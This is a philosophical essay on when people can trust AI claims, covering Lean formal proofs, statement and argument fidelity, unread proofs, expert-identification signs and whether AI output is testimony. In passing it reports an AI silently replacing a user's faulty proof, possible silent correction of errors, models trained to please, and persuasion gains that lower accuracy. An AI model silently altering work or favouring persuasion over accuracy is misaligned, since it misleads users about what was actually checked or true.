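In a machine check, Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim the author states in words, the artefact the tool runs, and the verdict the tool reports. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but no tool establishes that the formal statement matches the author's claim (statement fidelity).

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version in the post looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though its kernel would reject any attempted proof.

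A mistranslation that makes a true claim false is therefore fairly harmless, because the proof will fail. The dangerous mistranslations make the claim easier to prove. DeDeo and Duede mention an early attempt to formalise a theorem about prime numbers in another proof assistant, Isabelle. No number satisfied that attempt's definition of "prime", so the theorem held only because it applied to no numbers.

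The difference between these two kinds of mistake matters for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification, in which the definitions needed for the statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He says that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing, since a gap in the list would make the statement false, but it is no evidence against a superfluous entry, which would leave the statement true but weaker.

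People look for mistakes of this second kind by testing definitions on known cases. Testing whether 7 counts as prime would have exposed the error in the Isabelle definition at once. DeDeo and Duede point out that such tests, like any spot check, give only inductive support. Eigner and colleagues also propose changing one number or condition and running the check again. If the proof still passes even though the claim implies that the change should matter, the proof never used that number or condition.

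Sometimes only a claim's author can say which formal statement matches the intended meaning. Eigner and colleagues gave their own system the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Lean disproved the claim with 0.37 read as exact and proved it with 0.37 read as rounded.

They also hold that agreement between AI systems is never evidence of fidelity, because two systems can misread a claim in the same way. "Never" seems too strong, since systems that err independently would seldom make the same misreading, though systems with similar training may well do so.

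Outside mathematics, too, checking an artefact may not establish the claim made about it. An engineer could confirm that the AI's river software solves its equations correctly, but the council still wouldn't know whether the 2,000 settings describe its own river.

### Correct code for a faulty text

A Lean proof can prove the statement the author intended but use a different argument. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact argument-faithful if it also follows the author's route to the conclusion. DeDeo and Duede explain why this can matter. Suppose mathematicians already have a clumsy but trusted proof of a theorem, and somebody offers an elegant new one. They would learn nothing new from a Lean proof that takes some other route, and they still wouldn't know whether the elegant idea works.

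In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), on whom Eigner and colleagues draw, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT found the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a proof that Lean accepted. This proof establishes the theorem, but the user's argument is still wrong.

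The main case is the proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives (its rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma. The written and Lean proofs of these results use different infinite sums. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds on the effect of pressure, by substantially different arguments.

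None of this counts against the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The code can still prove the theorem from a weaker lemma if the remaining steps reach the conclusion. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in her own work, because she has only the text to rely on for the version with m + 4 derivatives.

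Bastounis and colleagues constructed another example to show how a translation can conceal a mistake in a definition. A textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so no such n exists, and neither does r. But an AI might translate "smallest" with Lean's function for the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of a set of natural numbers. For an empty set, that function returns 0 by default. Then n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

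They also prove that if the equation has nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a definition of this form picks out a number. This is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and which no algorithm can solve in general. Even a machine that could answer every halting question would have to try one n after another, and it would search forever if none worked.

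So no translator can correctly tell, for every text, whether it has a faithful translation. The result doesn't rule out a cautious translator that sometimes declines to answer. For example, it could refuse to translate the textbook until the author proved that n exists, a proof that a careful human referee would also demand.

The record of existing translators is a more practical reason for doubt. Bastounis and colleagues describe a 2026 project in which Meta announced Lean translations of 26 mathematics textbooks, after relying mainly on other AIs to check that the translations preserved the original meaning. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been translated. A critic who went through those translations couldn't find one without a fatal error.

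### The manuscripts of October 2026

According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie 2026), the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 fall into 372 families of related problems. Under half came with Lean code. Xena puts the share at about 45%, while Eigner and colleagues, citing OpenAI's repository, put it at about 42%.

The 45% is the share of papers with any Lean code, and the 42% is the share of "top-line" results, the main claims, that have a Lean version. The 45% should be the higher figure because some of the code covers only intermediate results. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed the code proved more. Reducing the 45% by that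 proportion (38 of 290) leaves about 39%, which is roughly consistent with the 42%.

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it seems, because all three had the same sign error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single error would probably have been in that group even if Lean gave no protection. Lean code might not have led anyone to correct the text either, because an AI translating the manuscript might have fixed the sign without mentioning it, as ChatGPT did with the wrong factors.

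How much the code helps depends on who is reading.

| Reader | Can check without Lean code | Can also check with Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Whether the cited works exist | Whether the code compiles, and whether it has gaps or extra axioms |
| Mathematician from another field | Single steps that use familiar methods | Whether the formal statement matches the printed one, if she reads Lean and knows the definitions |
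| Specialist | The whole argument, given enough time, and whether the result is new | Whether definitions peculiar to the field are right |

The layperson gains less than readers might infer from the table. She can learn that the code proves something but not what it proves, and a sound proof of a trivial statement would look the same to her. She may also lack a computer powerful enough to compile the proof. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

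The mathematician from another field probably gains most. She might follow only a few steps of the proof herself, but the code lets her accept the theorem once she has read the statement and its definitions. That can still be a lot of reading. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides.

A specialist who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the inferences, but she still has to read the written argument to find out whether it works.

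The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people and programs can divide the work of checking a proof. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, and released about 17 million lines of Lean. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, report that two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the next day that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Programs, including the new kernel that Breitner had just finished, checked the 17 million lines, which nobody could have read overnight. Human experts still had to judge whether the formal statement was the one that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. That statement says where a particular function equals zero, and it is short once Lean has a definition of the function.

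### Proofs that nobody has read

The dispute over whether a computer can give people a proof is older than Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) recounts that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether a proof that no mathematician had surveyed in full was still a proof. Haken wasn't troubled, and said that the computer could print the whole thing, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?"

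Tymoczko thought that accepting the theorem made mathematics depend partly on experience, because readers had to rely on evidence that the machine had worked properly. Tyler Burge disagreed in a 1998 paper that extended his account of memory and testimony to computers. He argued that a person can know a theorem a priori, without evidence from experience, by relying on a program's output. Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey accept this for programs like Appel and Haken's, which automate the steps a mathematician would take. They don't think it holds for a language model, whose workings are opaque, unless the model is combined with a proof checker. With a checker, they argue, people can gain a priori knowledge even from a proof too long for anyone to read.

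For a listener deciding whether to believe an AI, the label "a priori" matters less than whose reliability she depends on. Lean's developers wrote its kernel without any particular theorem in mind, thousands of other proofs have tested it, and a sceptic can run a different kernel. None of this is true of the AI's word. The kernel's result is more like a reading from a well-tested thermometer than testimony from an interested party.

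Kenny Easwaran proposed in 2009 that a proof should be transferable, meaning that it should convince a relevant expert "just by consideration of each of the steps in the proof" (quoted in Weatherall and Wolfson, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, 2026). He used the idea to explain why mathematicians don't count a probabilistic test as a proof, even when its chance of error is tiny. A reader of the published test has to trust that its author chose the numbers at random and didn't pick ones that would pass.

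The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't transferable in Easwaran's sense, because no expert can consider its 17 million lines one by one. But it avoids the fault he found in probabilistic tests, because the reader doesn't have to trust the author about anything in the file. She can run the check herself or ask a stranger to do it.

Even when AI proofs are written in ordinary prose, they may be harder to understand than human ones. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human version, which more often cited theorems already proved. This may be one reason some mathematicians find AI proofs hard to interpret, although the experiment didn't test how well anyone understood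 them.

Unread proofs also raise a problem for Hardwig, who held that a chain of people citing one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. The Navier–Stokes proof has 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and Gamburd says that nobody had publicly claimed to have read it in full when he wrote. If having the evidence means having followed the argument, the chain may end with a computer, and no person knows the theorem. It seems more plausible that someone who runs a reliable checker on a statement they understand also has evidence.

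Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof's epistemic value. They count a proof as valuable if it does what mathematicians need proofs to do, which includes supplying methods and ideas as well as justification. A correct proof that nobody understands may supply few methods or ideas, and some failed proofs have supplied many. This view of a proof's value is compatible with a Lean check giving a listener an excellent reason to believe a theorem.

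They also argue that a formal proof isn't what justifies mathematicians in believing a theorem, because logicians designed formal systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted. That fits theorems whose proofs people have read and discussed for years, but it is harder to accept for the newest proofs, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November 2026, the main reason anyone had for believing the hypothesis was that a formal proof had passed the checkers.

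## Subjects in which a layperson can check nothing

A proof checker helps only when someone can write the claim in a formal language. Most questions people ask an AI can't be written this way, and sometimes the listener can't assess any premise or inference in the answer. Such an answer is the limiting case of a partially checkable argument. This happens for several reasons, and the listener's position depends on which one applies.

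**Unknown vocabulary.** A mathematician explains that the trefoil, the simplest knot, isn't "slice", because every slice knot has "signature" zero and the trefoil doesn't. A listener who doesn't know the two terms can't judge either premise. She can still see that the conclusion follows from them, because she can recognize the form of the inference without understanding the words. She would have nothing to check only if the argument also skipped steps, as most technical arguments do.

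Some evidence takes a specialist to interpret. Suppose a doctor shows a patient his blood count and tells him that only one disease explains it. The patient understands the claim and can read the numbers, but he can't tell which diseases would produce them.

Some predictions are about outcomes that arrive too late to check. If an AI argues that a layer of clay will hold nuclear waste for 100,000 years, geologists can criticise its model, but nobody now alive will see whether the clay holds.

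Suppose an AI argues that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive today. The listener understands every word, but specialists have no agreed test to offer her. She can compare the premises with her own moral judgement, which is a kind of assessment, but nothing independent shows whether her judgement is any good.

In the first three cases, the argument gives the listener little or no direct justification, but it may still help her get justification from other people. A second doctor can refute "only one disease explains this" in a minute by naming another that does, whereas given only the diagnosis, he would have to start from the beginning. If nobody else will check the argument, it can help her only as evidence about the source.

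### Signs of expertise in an AI

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between experts: how they argue, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them (which includes credentials), what interests they have, and their track records. He had human experts in mind. Magnus argues that chatbots pose a new challenge to the strategies people use with more familiar sources. The challenge is greater for some of the five kinds of evidence than for others.

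The way an AI argues is almost no evidence of whether it is right. If a real specialist can defend her view smoothly 90% of the time and a bluffer 30% of the time, a listener who starts with even odds should be 75% confident, after a smooth defence, that the speaker is a specialist. But if an AI argues equally smoothly 99% of the time when it is right and 98% of the time when it is wrong, a smooth defence should raise the listener's confidence that it is right only from 50% to 50.3%. Goldman's best case was a debate in which one expert never manages a rebuttal. Two AIs will hardly ever give the listener that evidence, because each can always produce another reply.

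A layperson also can't safely infer much when an AI gives way. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a case in which a model's position shifted when the user stopped disputing the facts and demanded personal trust instead. Firmness isn't a good sign either. *AssertBench* (2025) tested how models respond when a user presents a fact as true or as false. Most of the models asserted a fact more often if they had misjudged it under neutral wording.

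Goldman mentions Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they did in the days of the sophists. Developers who train an AI to please its users reward demeanour in a similar way. According to *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A listener can see how little an AI's persuasiveness supports its conclusion by asking it, in a new conversation, to argue for the opposite one. If she can't tell which case is better, the quality of the original argument gave her no reason to believe its conclusion.

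Agreement is better evidence, provided the sources could have disagreed. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose X accepts a claim H, and the listener then learns that Y accepts it too. She should multiply her odds on H by

P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false).

If Y is a devoted follower who would agree with X whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 1. Y's agreement then adds no evidence, even though Y is exactly as reliable as X.

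Agreement between two AI models that learned from much the same text is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, but stronger than one witness repeating another. Suppose each model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a listener who starts with even odds should be 80% sure after one answer and 94% sure after two that agree. If instead, whenever one model is wrong, the other makes the same mistake 70% of the time, two matching answers should make her only 84% sure.

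The listener usually cannot learn that 70% figure. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a listener may treat experts' opinions as independent of each other. Goldman replied that the same third expert very often influences people in one field. His reply applies more strongly to models trained on the same books and websites.

Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, considers expert consensus the best sign. To avoid circularity, he has laypeople identify experts by their membership of the scientific community, which at its best selects people by training, open competition and criticism. An AI hasn't gone through that selection, but a listener can ask whether scientists agree with its conclusion. This works well for the blood count, but not for a result so new that scientists have no view of it.

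An AI's nearest equivalent to a credential is its score on a professional exam. Examiners test a small sample of the abilities a doctor needs, and assume that a person who has those probably has the others. A student who can name the causes of anaemia has usually also learned to notice when a patient is too ill to wait for test results. An AI may have one ability without the other, so the same score is weaker evidence of its competence. A trial in real clinics would be better evidence, but the patient would then be trusting whoever ran it.

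Interests are easier for a layperson to look into. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI has no financial interest of its own, but its developer may have one, as may a client who wrote its instructions. A patient can see without medical knowledge why he should be careful with an insurer's chatbot that advises against an expensive test. Checking for interests can only lower his trust, though, because non-experts can be honest and impartial too, as Grundmann points out.

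Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence, because luck is unlikely to explain repeated success on questions with thousands of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient. A hospital could establish an AI's track record faster than a person's, since it could test the AI on 10,000 old blood counts in a day, more than many doctors could read in a year.

A good record on checkable questions may not carry over to questions that can't be checked. A human expert's successes and her untested opinions come from the same training, which is some reason to expect them to be similarly good. But developers can reward an AI for correct answers only where they know the answers. Elsewhere they have to reward answers that people or other models rate highly, so an AI's excellent record in mathematics may reflect a kind of training that it never had for moral advice.

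How serious this is depends on why the listener can't check. If specialists can check but she can't, they can grade the AI's answers to similar questions, and she can look up its record. For the clay layer, they can grade only shorter forecasts, and a model that is right about ten years of seepage may omit a process that takes ten thousand. The moral question has no such record, because nobody can grade the answers without taking a side. Grundmann similarly excludes philosophy, mathematics, history, politics and biology, because he thinks work in these fields doesn't produce the predictions that a record needs. Proof checkers have weakened the case for excluding mathematics.

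### Whether using the signs takes expertise

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Levy argues that the signs can't do what Goldman wanted, even for human experts. He accepts that the signs are appropriate and that people use them. But he thinks that when a dispute between apparent experts persists, applying them correctly takes the expertise the novice lacks.

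Independence is his clearest example. Climate sceptics often accept that most scientists disagree with them but say that the consensus is groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other. Some reliance is proper. A biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and would doubt a hypothesis of her own that conflicted with it. The right amount varies by field, and only insiders know what it is.

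The other signs have similar problems. Working brake pads show that a mechanic can fit them, but not that the car needed new ones. Climate sceptics found allies with excellent credentials, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. The sceptics also point out that climate scientists depend on grants, and explaining why grants distort research less than oil company money does requires knowledge of the field.

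Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges questions outside her own field. Philosophers generally regard such judgements as unreliable. If a trained virologist shouldn't trust her own verdict on the economics of lockdowns, somebody with no training has even less reason to trust his.

Levy thinks the signs extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they employ. A viewer of Fox News and a reader of the *New York Times* both respond sensibly when a caption gives an expert's institution, but whether they end up with true beliefs depends on which sources they already trusted. Levy therefore wants societies to make reliable sources easier to recognise. He compares this to the trade associations and laws that protected buyers once cities had grown too large for people to know the sellers.

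Levy's argument is strongest where one side deliberately imitates expertise. It is weaker for Goldman's eclipse, since anyone who looks up on the right day learns something about the astronomer without trusting anybody. Levy more or less grants this, but replies that disputes with such easy tests don't last. That seems right, and the problem with AI lies in the questions that have no such test. A layperson can confirm that an AI gets many checkable things right. But to judge whether its success with ten years of seepage is evidence about 100,000 years, she would need a geologist's knowledge of how the two problems differ.

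In the blood count example, Levy's conclusion is less pessimistic than it sounds. A patient who accepts a hospital's test of the AI is relying on his trust in the hospital. Levy says such trust isn't groundless, and the test gives the patient a better reason to believe the AI than he had before.

### Knowledge without trust

Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, are more hopeful. They reject both Hardwig's reliance on trust and Goldman's search for evidence about the expert. A patient's recovery after treatment doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because the doctor may have guessed, or the patient may have recovered anyway. And a layperson who put enough work into investigating experts could have become one with the same effort.

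Their alternative relies on conversation with the expert. A patient who feels well learns at a routine check-up that he has a serious disease. If he simply believes the diagnosis, he doesn't yet know that it's true. But if he asks why, and the doctor settles his doubt by answering that nothing else plausibly explains his blood count, he has a reason to regard her as an expert and therefore to believe her. He can use this reason when his family asks him the same question, though he hasn't acquired the doctor's own reasons, which he couldn't assess.

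On this account, justification comes in degrees and is relative to a community. The patient is justified among people whose doubts he can answer, and the doctor is justified among a wider group because she can answer more doubts. Leefmann and Lesle accept the awkward consequence that a patient who gives in when the doctor invokes her authority is also justified, though only among people as credulous as he is. They deny that this makes truth a matter of agreement. The patient has knowledge only if the diagnosis is true and the doctor already knew it.

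The patient still seems to be relying on trust. When he accepts that nothing else explains the values, he is taking the doctor's word for another statement he can't check. In a subject where he can check nothing, he has to take her word for every answer she gives. He then has several pieces of bare testimony instead of one, and although they may fit together, a good bluffer's answers would too.

An AI makes this worse because it may be better than any doctor at settling doubts, whether or not it is right. Leefmann and Lesle rely partly on the expert's interest in keeping her reputation as a good informant. That interest gives her a reason not to settle a doubt with a bad answer, but an AI may not have it.

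### Whether anyone vouches for an AI's claim

A person who tells somebody something usually takes responsibility for it. On "assurance" theories of testimony, which Leefmann and Lesle review, the speaker invites the listener to rely on her, and the listener may blame her if the claim is false. The blogger TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that AI text lacks all of this, and describes a language model's sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Readers want an author to stake her reputation, answer questions and change her mind as she learns more. They also want to trace a claim to its origin. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both are relying on Eve, then Alice has only one accuser.

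Some readers objected in the comments that AI systems do investigate, and that GPT-5 had visibly corrected itself while working on a scientific problem. TsviBT replied that the essay meant deeper inquiry, the kind that creates interesting new concepts. The mathematics of 2026 makes that line harder to draw. But part of the essay's argument holds even if AIs have minds, because a person who posts an AI's text under her own name still hasn't given her own testimony.

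Another commenter imagined two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, which anyone can easily verify. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses. If an AI wrote both, the number still refutes the conjecture, but the accounts are worthless. The uncheckable parts of a technical argument differ somewhat from both. A river model that an AI made up is worthless too, but the value of a real one doesn't depend on anyone having witnessed anything. Another engineer could also build a second model and compare the results, which nobody can do with a veteran's memory.

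If nobody vouches for the text, perhaps an AI is more like an instrument. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models might be "indicators", like reliable clocks, rather than "informants". The philosopher Edward Craig drew this distinction between being told something by a person and learning it by observing him. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, and that users who treat them as meaningful are engaging in a kind of make-believe. He thinks that users can still gain knowledge this way, and connects the case with scientific instruments.

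Petruzella observes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people treat chatbots differently from thermometers. They check a thermometer's calibration, but they argue with a chatbot, accept its corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive. This behavior is good evidence about users but weaker evidence about chatbots, since people can be wrong about what they are talking to.

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) set out a case that chatbots make assertions. Informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and pretending, and they can defend a claim, explain it, and withdraw it when the evidence is against it. But critics say that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs, intentions, or any grasp of what their listeners think.

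The most relevant objection for a listener is in Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion*, which argues that only something that others can sanction can assert. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, losing credibility must be bad for the speaker, so it isn't enough that users keep track of a chatbot's credibility and that training responds to their ratings. For example, a thermometer could have a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrate itself after enough complaints. It would respond to criticism, but losing credibility wouldn't be bad for it, and it would be odd to say that it asserts anything.

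Perhaps the developer speaks through the chatbot. Philip Nickel proposes that a machine is like an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, and he is responsible for them. Williams and Bayne reply that a chatbot usually has no clear equivalent of the father, since nobody at the company chose to say anything about a particular patient's blood. They prefer to call a chatbot's claims "proto-assertions", a category they base on how children come to make assertions. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the view that chatbots speak for their developers, and leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak at all and adopting a broader notion of responsibility.

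Defenders of AI testimony can stop calling a machine's sentences assertions and still hold that they inform people just as assertions do, because all that matters is whether a reliable process produced them. Almotahari calls this fallback position "quasi-assertion". In an example from Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman, an airport loudspeaker announces a change of gate, and passengers learn of it in the same way whether an employee or a computer produced the announcement.

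Almotahari replies that when one person successfully informs another, the speaker considers the listener's purpose and tries to get things right for her. This is a form of respect, and the listener owes it in return. Nobody owes it to a language model, so a language model can't give it. He concludes that either quasi-assertion requires this respect and language models can't do it, or it doesn't and quasi-assertion is a different way of passing on knowledge from informing.

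The passengers can accept that second option without much discomfort. They will find the right gate either way.

### If an AI's word isn't testimony

None of these arguments shows that an AI's word is weak evidence. A good thermometer is better evidence of the temperature than a neighbour's sincere guess, even though a thermometer can't vouch for its reading. But if Burge's acceptance principle covers only speakers, a listener isn't entitled to accept an AI's claim merely because she understands it and has no reason to doubt it. She also needs evidence that the AI is reliable on questions of that kind. Followers of Hume will say that she needs such evidence for human testimony too.

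She can get that evidence for the blood count. She probably can't get it for the clay layer, for the same reason that a laboratory learns very little about a thermometer's readings at 1,000 degrees by testing it between 0 and 100.

A layperson who relies on an AI instead of an engineer also loses a deterrent, because an engineer knows she can lose her licence for signing a false calculation. The remedy is to find a person who will vouch for the AI's work. If a geologist reviews the AI's model and signs the report, the public has a geologist's testimony, with everything that normally comes with it. If she signs without reading the report, the public has her word for something she doesn't know.

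An AI can also cite people who have already vouched for a claim. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) holds that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Much of what a model writes about blood diseases presumably comes from knowledgeable doctors, but training tends to preserve general patterns better than who made a claim or what later counted against it. If the AI can name a textbook and quote the passage, the patient need not rely on the AI's word alone. He can confirm that the passage exists, then trust its author as he would any other doctor.

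*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* would require something like this in high-stakes settings. An AI could assert or deny a claim only if it could produce grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined". That answer would be sensible for the clay layer, where a confident yes could do lasting harm, but the AI would also have to give it to most moral questions, however good its arguments were.

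The rule that an AI's bare word counts for nothing without a relevant record does the least harm where it seems harshest. Under this rule, ten uncheckable sentences count for no more than one, so an argument about clay that nobody examines gives the listener no more reason to believe its conclusion than a bare verdict would. A moral argument is different because she can test its premises against cases she feels sure about and reject the ones that fail. She may judge badly, but she isn't taking anyone's word, so it doesn't matter to her whether the AI is someone who can give it.
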